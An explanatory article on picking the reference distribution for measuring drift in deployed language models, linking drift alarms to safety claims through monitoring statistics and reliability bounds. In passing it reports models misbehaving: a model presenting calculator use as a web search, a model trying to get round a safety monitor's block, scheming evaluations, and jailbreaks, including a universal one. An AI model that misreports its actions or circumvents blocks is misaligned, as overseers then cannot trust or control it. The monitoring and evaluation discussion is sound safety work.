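# Choosing the reference distribution against which AI deployment drift is measured

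## What does it mean to measure drift against a reference?

In drift detection, a part of machine-learning monitoring, an engineer compares the inputs a system now receives with a reference set saved earlier, and treats a large enough difference as a reason to re-examine how the system behaves. For a narrow model, such as an image classifier, the training data is an obvious reference. A large language model answers questions on topics as varied as homework, code and illness, and its training data is too broad to serve as a reference.

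Deployment traffic means the inputs that users send to a released model through stated products at a stated time. The reference distribution, or reference, is the body of inputs, with their frequencies, against which someone compares later traffic. Drift is a change in the distribution of deployment traffic relative to the reference, so the same week of traffic can have drifted far from one reference and hardly at all from another. A drift detector compares a sample of traffic with the reference and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

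### Safety claims and their conditions

A safety claim is a statement about harmful behaviour that a developer supports with evidence, usually for stated conditions of use. A safety case is the structured argument that ties such claims to their evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They quote the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which a safety case argues that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI versions mostly argue for safety at release, whereas engineers in older industries maintain the case from the start of design until they retire the system.

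The conditions matter because a fault does harm only when some input triggers it. Software engineers describe use by an operational profile: the kinds of demand a system meets and how often each occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the idea to language models. In the simplest setting the probability of failure is a weighted sum,

P(failure) = Σ P(x) · F(x),

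where P(x) is the share of use that demand x makes up and F(x) is the failure rate on that demand. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the easier set nine times in ten would get a right answer about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%, from the same model. Zhao writes about reliability and keeps safety apart from it, since a safety argument also needs an analysis of hazards and threats. The dependence on use is common to both.

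Published safety cases can be vague about these conditions, and a detector cannot check traffic against a condition that was never written down. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the case covered "internal deployment" but did not fully specify which teams would use the model or for what. They could not tell whether it extended to all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

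In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported simulating the new model's work on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explicitly declined to treat this result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, because they use the model differently. The internal tasks and their frequencies are an example of an evaluated distribution, meaning the inputs on which a developer gathered its safety evidence.

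### From a sample of prompts to an alarm

Many drift detectors reduce each input to a few numbers and then run a statistical test on those numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested this pipeline on images in *Failing Loudly*.

The engineer first draws a sample of recent prompts and a sample from the reference. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) use 1,000 prompts for each in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. If the step that turns inputs into numbers has to be trained, Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to the software library Alibi Detect, recommends using separate data from the same source as the reference sample, because training on the sample itself can make the detector oversensitive.

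Raw text is hard to compare because two prompts can mean the same thing but have few words in common. One option is to have a language model convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Another is to sort prompts into categories. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. Its algorithm groups the reference embeddings into clusters, assigns each new prompt to the nearest cluster, and compares each cluster's share of the reference prompts with its share of the new ones. Using more clusters made the method more sensitive, with little further gain past six to ten.

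A detector can only find changes that affect the features it uses. Many different prompts have the same features, so traffic can change while the features stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues think this is very unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately, and they do not offer their method as a defence against adversaries. This is a real gap for language models, because some of their users are adversarial.

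Next comes a distance. For cluster shares it may be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set of shares lies from the midpoint of the two; with logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. For embeddings a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = ‖μₚ − μ_q‖²,

the squared distance between the average positions of the two samples after a mathematical function, the kernel, has mapped them into a richer space. There a difference in spread or shape moves the average as well. An engineer can also train a classifier to tell reference prompts from new ones. If it does no better than chance on prompts it has not met, it has found no drift.

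Two samples from the same source differ by chance, so the engineer needs to know how large a distance chance alone produces. A permutation test pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the distance for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large as the observed one. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed beforehand, often 0.05. That threshold is also the false-alarm rate, as Seldon notes, so a detector that runs once a day at 0.05 on traffic that never changes would still raise about 18 alarms a year.

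An alarm means only that the test rejected the hypothesis H₀: p = q, where p is the distribution behind the reference sample and q the distribution behind the traffic. It doesn't show how large the change is. Suppose 40% of the reference prompts concern code, 35% writing and 25% health, while this month's shares are 30%, 35% and 35%. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a chi-squared test, the standard test for counts in categories, gives a p-value of about 2 in 10 million, and the detector raises an alarm. With 100 prompts on each side, the p-value is about 0.21 and there is no alarm. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ, is 0.011 in both cases. The absence of an alarm may only mean that the sample was small, while a huge sample sets off alarms over trivial differences. For that reason, one of the detectors in DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a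 guide to another monitoring library, counts at most 75 inputs towards the sample size in its test.

A drift alarm does not establish that the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly. To judge whether a shift is damaging, they propose using the detector to pick out the inputs most typical of the new traffic, labelling them correctly and counting the model's errors on them.

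### A shifted population and a single odd prompt

In the invented case above, every health question may be ordinary, and only the mix of questions has changed. Conversely, a single prompt can be unlike anything in the reference even when the traffic as a whole hasn't changed. Engineers call such an input "out of distribution", but they need to specify the reference for the term to have meaning.

The two conditions need different tests. Rabanser and colleagues say their framework cannot decide whether a given input is out of distribution, because it compares whole samples. A detector for single inputs scores each one, for instance by the distance from its embedding to its nearest neighbours in the reference. DataEval recommends running both, since a batch can pass the drift test while containing a few real anomalies. Suppose that five of 1,000 prompts ask for help growing a pathogen and the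 clustering files them under health. The health share rises from 25% to 25.5%, which does not trigger the drift test. A drift test is therefore unsuitable for finding individual requests where a single answer could do serious damage.

### Four candidates for the reference

Developers of general-purpose models have four narrower bodies of prompts to choose from.

- Post-training data consists of the prompts and model answers with which a developer teaches an already trained model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests; Seegmiller and Preum define drift relative to prompts of this kind.
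- A safety evaluation set is a collection of prompts on which the developer scored the model's behaviour before release.
- Red-team prompts are inputs that people or automated attackers wrote in order to make a model misbehave.
- Early-deployment traffic is the record of what users sent in the first period after release.

### Four kinds of safety claim

A rate claim sets an upper limit on how often harmful outputs occur in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of roughly 3 in 100,000 or more. Zhao gives a more detailed example, in which the operator of an imagined customer-support model accepts a version only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a severe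 failure. That claim applies only to stated customers and within stated limits of time and change.

Rate claims can also be wrong when there is little drift. Williams and colleagues forecast the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, by replaying older conversations through GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 but measured 35.2 after release. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A detector that monitored only the prompts would have detected little change.

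A coverage claim is a claim that the developer tested every important kind of use, however rare. For example, Anthropic ran a standard set of evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 that covered the areas of its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. These evaluations support a coverage claim if those areas include every important kind of use. They don't measure how often a behavior occurs in deployment, because Anthropic chose how many prompts to use for each area.

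Zhao uses a classic study of IBM software to show how far the two aims can diverge. About a third of the faults observed in that study were of a kind that each surfaced on average once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. Rare faults therefore barely affect a claim about the failure rate, but one of them may be the main safety concern, and a sample of ordinary traffic will probably miss it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's traffic-based method at about one in 200,000 messages.

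A robustness claim is a claim that the model withstands people who try to make it misbehave. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's training to refuse, and took half of them from an attacker program that had supplied none of the training data. In a harder test, attackers could adapt over several turns and had n attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. The score does not depend on how common such attacks are among users. A single success can damage the claim, as when participants in Anthropic's bug bounty against its safety classifiers found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many different requests.

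A generalisation claim holds that behaviour taught in post-training carries over to the inputs a model receives in use. The natural evidence for it is a test that differs from the training. After GPT-6 Astra had finished training, OpenAI built such a test to see what a model does after a second model blocks a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

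### What connects an alarm to a claim

Suppose a detector shows that traffic has moved away from a set of prompts. If the model failed on one in 100,000 of them, users have moved away from prompts it was shown to handle well, and a claim about its failure rate based on those prompts needs new evidence. If the prompts were attacks and the model failed on a third of them, the same alarm may mean only that fewer users are attacking. If nobody ever scored the model on those prompts, the alarm shows that usage has changed, but the safety of that usage is as uncertain as before.

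A drift alarm, or the lack of one, is evidence about a safety claim only if the developer knows something about how the model behaved on the reference. If the model behaved badly there, traffic that resembles the reference is not evidence of safety. The question for each of the four candidate references is therefore what the developer knows about the model's behaviour on it, and which kind of safety claim that knowledge can support.

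## Why can the training data not be the reference for a general-purpose model?

A narrow classifier's training set shows what kind of input the engineers built the model for and, because every training image has a correct label, how often the model gets such inputs right. In one example from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), a network misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 small photographs it had trained on, so an engineer has some reason to trust its answer on a new photograph much like those. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, still teaches that a model's uncertainty due to lack of knowledge should be low inside the training set and high outside it.

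Comparing new inputs with the training data can take little computation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find the runway in images of a landing approach. For each training image they computed brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. Their detector rejected any later image with an extreme value on one of the four. Even here, they had to remove about 36% of the 12,212 original images before training because those images showed approaches outside the system's stated operating conditions.

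### A corpus without usable frequencies

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then post-trained. The pretraining corpus is the obvious counterpart of the classifier's training set, but few people can inspect one. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) notes that the training data of language models is often inaccessible or too large to explore. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) required a model whose data was open at every stage of training, and only OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3 qualified among the open models considered. Lack of access is mainly a problem for outsiders such as auditors, since a developer has its own corpus.

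An outsider would probably struggle to recover the corpus by questioning the model. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Shi and colleagues tested it on texts from OLMo 2's training data and unseen texts of similar vocabulary and, where they could match them, quality and date. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a training text above an unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. On pretraining text, a method based on the probability the model assigns to the words scored 0.56. The best method averaged 0.68 over all training stages. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites an explanation from Duan and colleagues, whose own tests did barely better than chance: a model is trained on most of a huge corpus only about once, and near-duplicates make it harder to separate texts that were in the corpus from texts that weren't.

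The size of the training data is a smaller obstacle for a rich developer. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) converted 260 gigabytes of text, consisting of 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its post-training data, into embeddings in about two days on eight graphics processors.

The harder problem is that the corpus doesn't represent how people use the model. A drift test compares frequencies, and the frequencies in a web corpus reflect what people publish and what the developer filtered out. Users write prompts rather than web pages, and they ask for different things in different proportions. A test of prompts against the corpus would therefore raise an alarm every day from the first. An engineer could subtract the distance measured in the first month and watch for changes from there, but the first month's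 traffic would then be the reference.

### Most common tasks have a near match

The alternative is to ignore frequencies and check whether the corpus contains anything like a given prompt, which it does for many prompts. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, meaning training texts that pose the same task as a test question, or a more general one, in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. Both figures are lower bounds. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a function that does so by a different method.

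The evidence is thinner for other material. The same search found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short narratives. Literal overlap is also rare. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora and found matches for under 0.3% of the items in nine of twelve benchmarks. These results are also for benchmark questions, not user prompts. The claim that a web corpus contains something similar to almost every prompt is well supported for routine coding tasks and a reasonable guess for much else.

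Finding a prompt's match in the training data takes a very large search, though. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate the natural rate of semantic duplicates at about 4 in 10,000 items. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 training texts has about a two-in-three chance of containing no duplicate of a given prompt. Samples of that size, which are common in drift tests, would therefore make familiar prompts look new.

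Closeness in embedding space is also a poor guide to what the model has learned. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the MuSR questions, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on the corpus texts with the most similar embeddings, which were not duplicates, barely changed accuracy.

Researchers who want text that is clearly unfamiliar to a model now have to create it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a small model from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then adding typing errors to make the input unfamiliar. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text blurry for models trained on web-scale text.

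### Perplexity barely registers the shift

If nobody can search the corpus well, the model might serve as a summary of it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ),

where n is the number of words or word pieces and p is the probability the model gave to each one after seeing those before it. A model that gave every word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Text unlike anything in training should score high.

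Seegmiller and Preum tried this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They formed 192 pairs of prompt sets that differed in time, user group or place, and 72 pairs drawn at random from all the English prompts. For each pair, they trained a model further on the first set and measured its perplexity on the second. They also computed MAUVE, which compares embeddings and is close to 1 for similar sets and to 0 for very different ones. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

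| How the two sets differ | Perplexity (higher means more shift) | MAUVE (lower means more shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.0086 (0.01) | 0.96 (0.01) |
| User group | 0.0075 (0.01) | 0.61 (0.19) |
| Time | 0.0100 (0.01) | 0.54 (0.17) |
| Place | 0.0186 (0.02) | 0.05 (0.11) |

Perplexity as defined above cannot fall below 1, so these figures are on some other scale. Seegmiller and Preum do not explain it, so only comparisons between rows are safe. Prompts from a later period score 0.0014 above the random split, a small fraction of the standard deviation, and prompts from a different user group score below the random split. Prompts from a different place do stand out, at about twice the random value, but with a wide spread. MAUVE separates all three from the random split.

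Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining is the reason, because the models were trained on so much text that almost every prompt has low perplexity. This remains a hypothesis, since all three of their base models were pretrained and they had no unpretrained model for comparison. Repetitive prompts may also contribute. Perplexity depends on how predictable a text is as well as on how familiar it is, and Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send the same template repeatedly. Such prompts are easy to predict whatever the reference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to classifier-based detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that these detectors wrongly treat uncertainty as unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data do not fix this.

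Low perplexity did not mean good answers either. On prompts from a different user group, the models lost 87% of comparisons with models trained on that group's own prompts.

### Familiar text is not safe behaviour

Even if the training corpus were public and perfectly searchable, it would be a poor reference for safety, because the developer never scored the model's conduct on it. The model learns to continue both chemistry textbooks and abusive forum posts. A request for help with a nerve agent may consist entirely of chemistry that is familiar from the corpus, but that resemblance is no reason to expect the model to refuse.

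Guérin and colleagues drew the underlying distinction for classifiers. With the training data as the reference, they separate inputs that are out of distribution from inputs that are out of the model's scope, meaning that the model gets them wrong. With f(x) for the model's answer and Ω(x) for the correct one, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A network may recognise an overexposed photograph unlike any it trained on, yet misclassify an ordinary one. In the weighted sum given earlier for the probability of failure, P(x) · F(x), a drift detector monitors the input frequencies, P, but scope depends on the model's failures, F.

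To see how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues asked what a perfect out-of-distribution detector would achieve. They paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three showed classes absent from the network's training data, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images deliberately altered to fool the network. They tested each pairing on two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a detector that always distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

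Even when the unfamiliar images come from classes the network wasn't trained on, so that it is wrong on all of them by definition, a detector of unfamiliar images missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case, all of them on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were distorted or attacked, and it also rejected many distorted images that the network had classified correctly. There is no agreed point at which a distorted image becomes unfamiliar, so any cut-off is a choice. In one series, accuracy fell from 94% on the original images to 80%, 55% and 38% as they grew brighter.

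They then compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the detectors were meant to catch unfamiliar images or errors. Removing the misclassified training images from one detector's reference raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small but statistically clear, and it supports building the reference from inputs on which the model behaved well.

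All of this concerns images with one correct label. The distinction applies unchanged to language models, but someone has to judge each reply, and the same prompt may get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. Scope then becomes a failure rate for each kind of prompt, which takes more work to measure.

### Runtime monitoring since then

Guérin and colleagues wanted researchers to judge detectors by the errors they catch. Dario and colleagues keep that aim but make comparison with training data one of three monitors. An operating-domain monitor checks conditions that engineers specified in advance, such as the aircraft's position and angle. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. A model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of error. Perplexity would count as a model-scope signal because it comes from the model's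 output. Dario and colleagues warn that an unusual model-scope signal may reflect either an unfamiliar input or a model error on a familiar one.

The runway network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone caught errors on 4% to 5% of the images. Together they caught errors on 9.7%, nearly half of the total errors, but also rejected another 31.1% of images that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this loss too great for safety-critical use.

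The training data was most useful as the reference when images were corrupted. At the mildest level of random noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. The model-scope monitor caught about one error in eight.

### What pretraining data can still flag

A language model also receives inputs that its corpus hardly covers. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can drop abruptly when the input switches to another language or highly specialised jargon. Zhilin Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives new laws, dialects, tools and programming interfaces as further examples.

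Zhilin Zhao also proves that training cannot guarantee good behaviour on a kind of input that occurs in use but never in training, unless some further assumption ties the new inputs to the old. Two possible worlds can agree on all the training data but require opposite answers to the new inputs. A learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answers in both, and in at least one world it is wrong.

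Pretraining data can thus give a real warning, but an engineer seldom needs the corpus to get it. A language identifier finds rare languages, and a format check finds new file types. For recent events, Song and colleagues describe researchers who collect text published after a model's training cutoff, though this collection goes stale as models are updated. *Excess Separability* notes that when two sets of text differ by date, a classifier can tell them apart without using the model.

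Such a flag is modest evidence about a safety claim. If 2% of prompts arrive in a language with little text on the web, the developer has a reason to doubt a coverage claim until it has tested that language. The flag can't settle a claim about the failure rate, because it doesn't measure how often the model fails. The absence of flags is even weaker evidence, since a jailbreak in plain English raises none.

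A developer who used a safety evaluation set as the reference would still get most of the useful flags that the training data provides. The evaluation set is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so a prompt unlike anything in the corpus will usually be unlike anything in the evaluation set too, unless the developer wrote tests for that case. The developer also knows how the model behaved on the evaluation set.

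## How far does a safety result carry over when usage changes?

A developer who has tested a model can calculate an upper limit on how often it will fail in use, provided the tests resemble that use. Reliability engineers developed the calculation for systems they expect to pass every test, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system fails on each demand with an unknown probability q, and it passes N independent tests. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − q)ᴺ. The engineer rules out every q that would make a clean run less likely than some small α, usually 0.05. The largest q that remains satisfies

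(1 − q)ᴺ = α, which gives q ≈ ln(1/α) / N.

For α = 0.05 the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so the 95% bound is 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.10%.

Kaur (2026) applies the rule to language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, its rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Williams and colleagues tested a claim about ChatGPT with a limit of 3 in 100,000, and supporting that claim by this rule alone would take about 100,000 tests without a failure.

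IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets conditions for the calculation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) list them in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. There must be more than 100 tests and no failures, the tests must be independent, and the engineer must have an adequate way to detect any failure. The tests must also have the same distribution as the demands in operation, so if one kind of incident makes up 2% of demands, it should make up 2% of the tests.

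Nuclear engineers can meet most of these conditions. A protection system normally resets after each shutdown, which keeps the tests independent, and the correct response to a simulated incident is nearly always to shut the reactor down. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. If the system passed all 5,000, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.09% on the probability of failure per demand, at 99% confidence. The condition on frequencies is harder to meet because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of incident will occur.

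### The scale factor

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how the bound changes when demands occur at different frequencies in testing and in use. They divide the demands into classes. Class i makes up a share p̂ᵢ of the N tests, or nᵢ = N·p̂ᵢ tests, and a share pᵢ of use. Its failure probability qᵢ is unknown. The failure probability in use is the weighted sum Σ pᵢqᵢ, and the bound is the highest value of this sum that remains plausible after N tests without a failure.

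The probability of a clean run is now the product of (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ over all classes. Each factor is at most exp(−qᵢnᵢ), so if the product is at least α, then

Σ qᵢnᵢ ≤ ln(1/α) ≈ 3.

The left-hand side is the number of failures one would expect in the whole test run, so the clean run limits that number to about three. In the worst case, these three expected failures fall where they do the most harm in use. Assigning one of them to class i means setting qᵢ to 1/nᵢ, which adds pᵢ/nᵢ to the failure probability in use. The worst case therefore assigns all three to the class with the highest pᵢ/nᵢ, and the bound becomes

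max(pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/α) = S · ln(1/α) / N, where S = max(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ).

S is the scale factor, the largest ratio of a class's frequency in use to its frequency in testing. If the two mixes match, S is 1 and the bound is 3/N again. If they differ, at least one class is more common in use than in testing, so S is above 1. So any change of mix weakens the bound, even a shift towards demands the system handles well, because a clean run gives no evidence about which classes are easier.

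The same multiplier applies when some tests fail. The failure rate in use is at most S times the failure rate on the test mix, because pᵢ ≤ S·p̂ᵢ for every i, and so Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ S·Σ p̂ᵢqᵢ.

### Six tests for a tenth of the demand

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the result with 3,000 clean tests in five classes. One class receives only six tests, and its share of use then rises by ten percentage points while the largest class's share falls by the same amount.

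| Class | Tests | Share of tests | New share of use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 |

The scale factor is 51, so the bound rises from 0.10% to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because the approximation is rough for a class with so few tests. Six tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%, but the formula gives 50%. Even by the exact figure, a system that seemed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands might now fail once in 25. Bishop and Povyakalo also describe the change as a loss of relevant tests, with the 3,000 tests equivalent to only about 59 for the new mix.

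With 300 more tests of class 3, the bound for the new mix would have stayed at about 0.10%. But extra tests only help if the developer adds them to the class that grows. If class 1 had grown by ten points instead, its 234 tests would have had to cover 17.8% of use, and the bound would have been about 0.23%. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table has 0.22% for this worst case, but their text gives an increase by a factor of 2.3, which matches the formula.) To protect the original bound against a ten-point rise in any class, the developer needs 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, or 1,500 on top of the original 3,000.

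Bishop and Povyakalo expect such padding to add a modest number of tests in practice. In their example, giving each of 50 very rare classes at least five tests adds no more than 250 tests to a programme of 4,600. That seems right for a reactor, which has a known list of possible incidents. The number of extra tests is harder to predict for a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what its users might ask.

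### A clean result needs a linking assumption

The scale factor has no upper limit, so Kaur argues that a developer can't infer anything about use from a clean test result without adding an assumption that links the two distributions.

One example shows that a safety result may not carry over when usage changes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to every prompt in some region A and to no others. Let A make up one in 100,000 of the prompts from which the developer draws the tests, but 90% of the prompts in use. A run of 520 tests then has a 99.5% chance of missing A, in which case the developer reports a clean result while 90% of prompts in use get harmful answers. A larger test run might find A, but for a run of any size, a harmful region could be rare enough among the test prompts to be missed.

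The test result does not rule out a model as bad as the one in the counterexample, although nobody expects a real model to be that bad. Reassurance therefore has to come from knowledge of how the model is used. Kaur also measured how far public benchmarks are from real conversations, and the gap is a reason not to assume that benchmark results carry over to real use.

One possible linking assumption is a limit on the scale factor. If no class of demand is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, 3,000 clean tests still support a bound of 1%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes another assumption, that benchmarks approximate the unknown distribution of use, and weights their results by how often each kind of task occurs. Zhao points out that weighting can't replace observations from regions that the tests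 left out. The ratio of use to testing is infinite for a class with no tests.

A limit on the total variation distance also works. This distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other,

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives a standard result, which it credits to Ben-David and colleagues:

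failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + TV.

This bound stays finite even for a class with no tests, because a class that grows from nothing to 1% of use can add at most one percentage point of failures. But it is often very loose. In the five-class example the distance is 0.10, so the bound is 10.1%, about twice what the scale factor gives. The paper calls the result over-pessimistic because the bound allows the errors to lie anywhere, including exactly where demand has grown.

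### Traffic, reference and tests

A drift detector's reference may not be the test set. The consequence follows from simple algebra. Let rᵢ be the share of class i in the reference. Then

pᵢ/p̂ᵢ = (pᵢ/rᵢ) × (rᵢ/p̂ᵢ).

The ratio of traffic to tests equals the ratio of traffic to reference times the ratio of reference to tests. However long the detector runs, it provides evidence only about how traffic compares with the reference. It can therefore check a claim about the failure rate only if the developer knows the ratio of reference to tests.

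Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the tests but 4% of both the reference and today's traffic. There is no drift, but medical questions are four times as common in use as in testing, so the true bound is at least four times 3/N. Now suppose legal questions make up 10% of the tests, 2% of the reference and 6% of today's traffic. Their share is triple that in the reference, so the detector may well raise an alarm. But they are still rarer in use than in testing, so their growth doesn't weaken the bound.

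If the reference has the same class frequencies as the test set, the ratio of reference frequency to test frequency is 1 for every class. With any other reference, the developer can measure that ratio once and multiply it by the change the detector later measures. For example, if no class is more than three times as common in the reference as in the tests, and no class is more than twice as common in current traffic as in the reference, the scale factor is at most six.

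Using a detector this way requires estimating each class's share of traffic, which is uncertain when the sample is small. By the rule of three, a class that never appears among 1,000 logged prompts could still make up 0.3% of traffic. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses the reliability of groups of language-model agents, handles this uncertainty by allowing for a range of prior beliefs about usage instead of a single one.

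### Why an average distance misses a rare class

Suppose a class of dangerous requests grows from one in a million prompts to one in 10,000, while everything else shrinks slightly. The ratio of new to old frequency for this class is 100, but the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is about 0.0001.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants to show that failures occur at most once in a million demands needs about 3 million clean tests, about three of them from the rare class. After that class grows, the formula gives a bound of one in 10,000, which is a hundredfold increase. (The exact increase is about 63-fold, because three clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 63% in that class.) Bishop and Povyakalo use the same pair of frequencies to warn that a rare class can raise a bound by two orders of magnitude.

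The same change is negligible for a developer with 3,000 clean tests and a bound of 0.10%. Even if the model failed on every request in the class, the bound would rise only to about 0.11%. Whether a distance of 0.0001 is small or large therefore depends on the failure rate that the developer claims.

A test of the whole distribution has almost no chance of detecting such a change in a rare class of requests. Even after the class has grown, nine in ten samples of 1,000 prompts will contain no request from it. In samples of that size, chance alone typically moves the measured share of a class that makes up 40% of traffic by about 1.5 percentage points, which is over a hundred times the real change in the rare class's share.

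The same weakness appears in experiments with much larger groups. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) added noise to one subgroup of an artificial dataset and varied the subgroup's size. Common detectors caught the change only when the subgroup was a large part of the data. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) proposes searching through subgroups separately, and this method beat the other detectors when the affected subgroup was small. One subgroup in that paper made up 7.5% of the test data, 750 times the share of the dangerous requests above.

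It is better to count the rare class directly. In 100,000 prompts, the expected number of dangerous requests would rise from 0.1 before the change to ten after it, a clear difference. But someone has to anticipate the class and recognise its members reliably. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt in 1,000 would add about 100 false hits to the ten real ones.

### What the bound takes for granted

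The scale factor depends only on how often each class occurs, so the tests must represent use within each class. If the questions in a "health" class shift from diet to overdoses, the scale factor stays at 1, although the old tests provide little evidence about the new questions. Even wording can matter. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

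*More Agents, More Reliable?* tries to meet this condition by building classes from features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. Narrower classes make the condition more plausible but leave fewer tests in each. Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their prompts in response to the model's defences. Zhao therefore recommends separate adversarial tests and worst-case reasoning for claims about security. The scale factor is useful for claims about rates but does little for claims about robustness.

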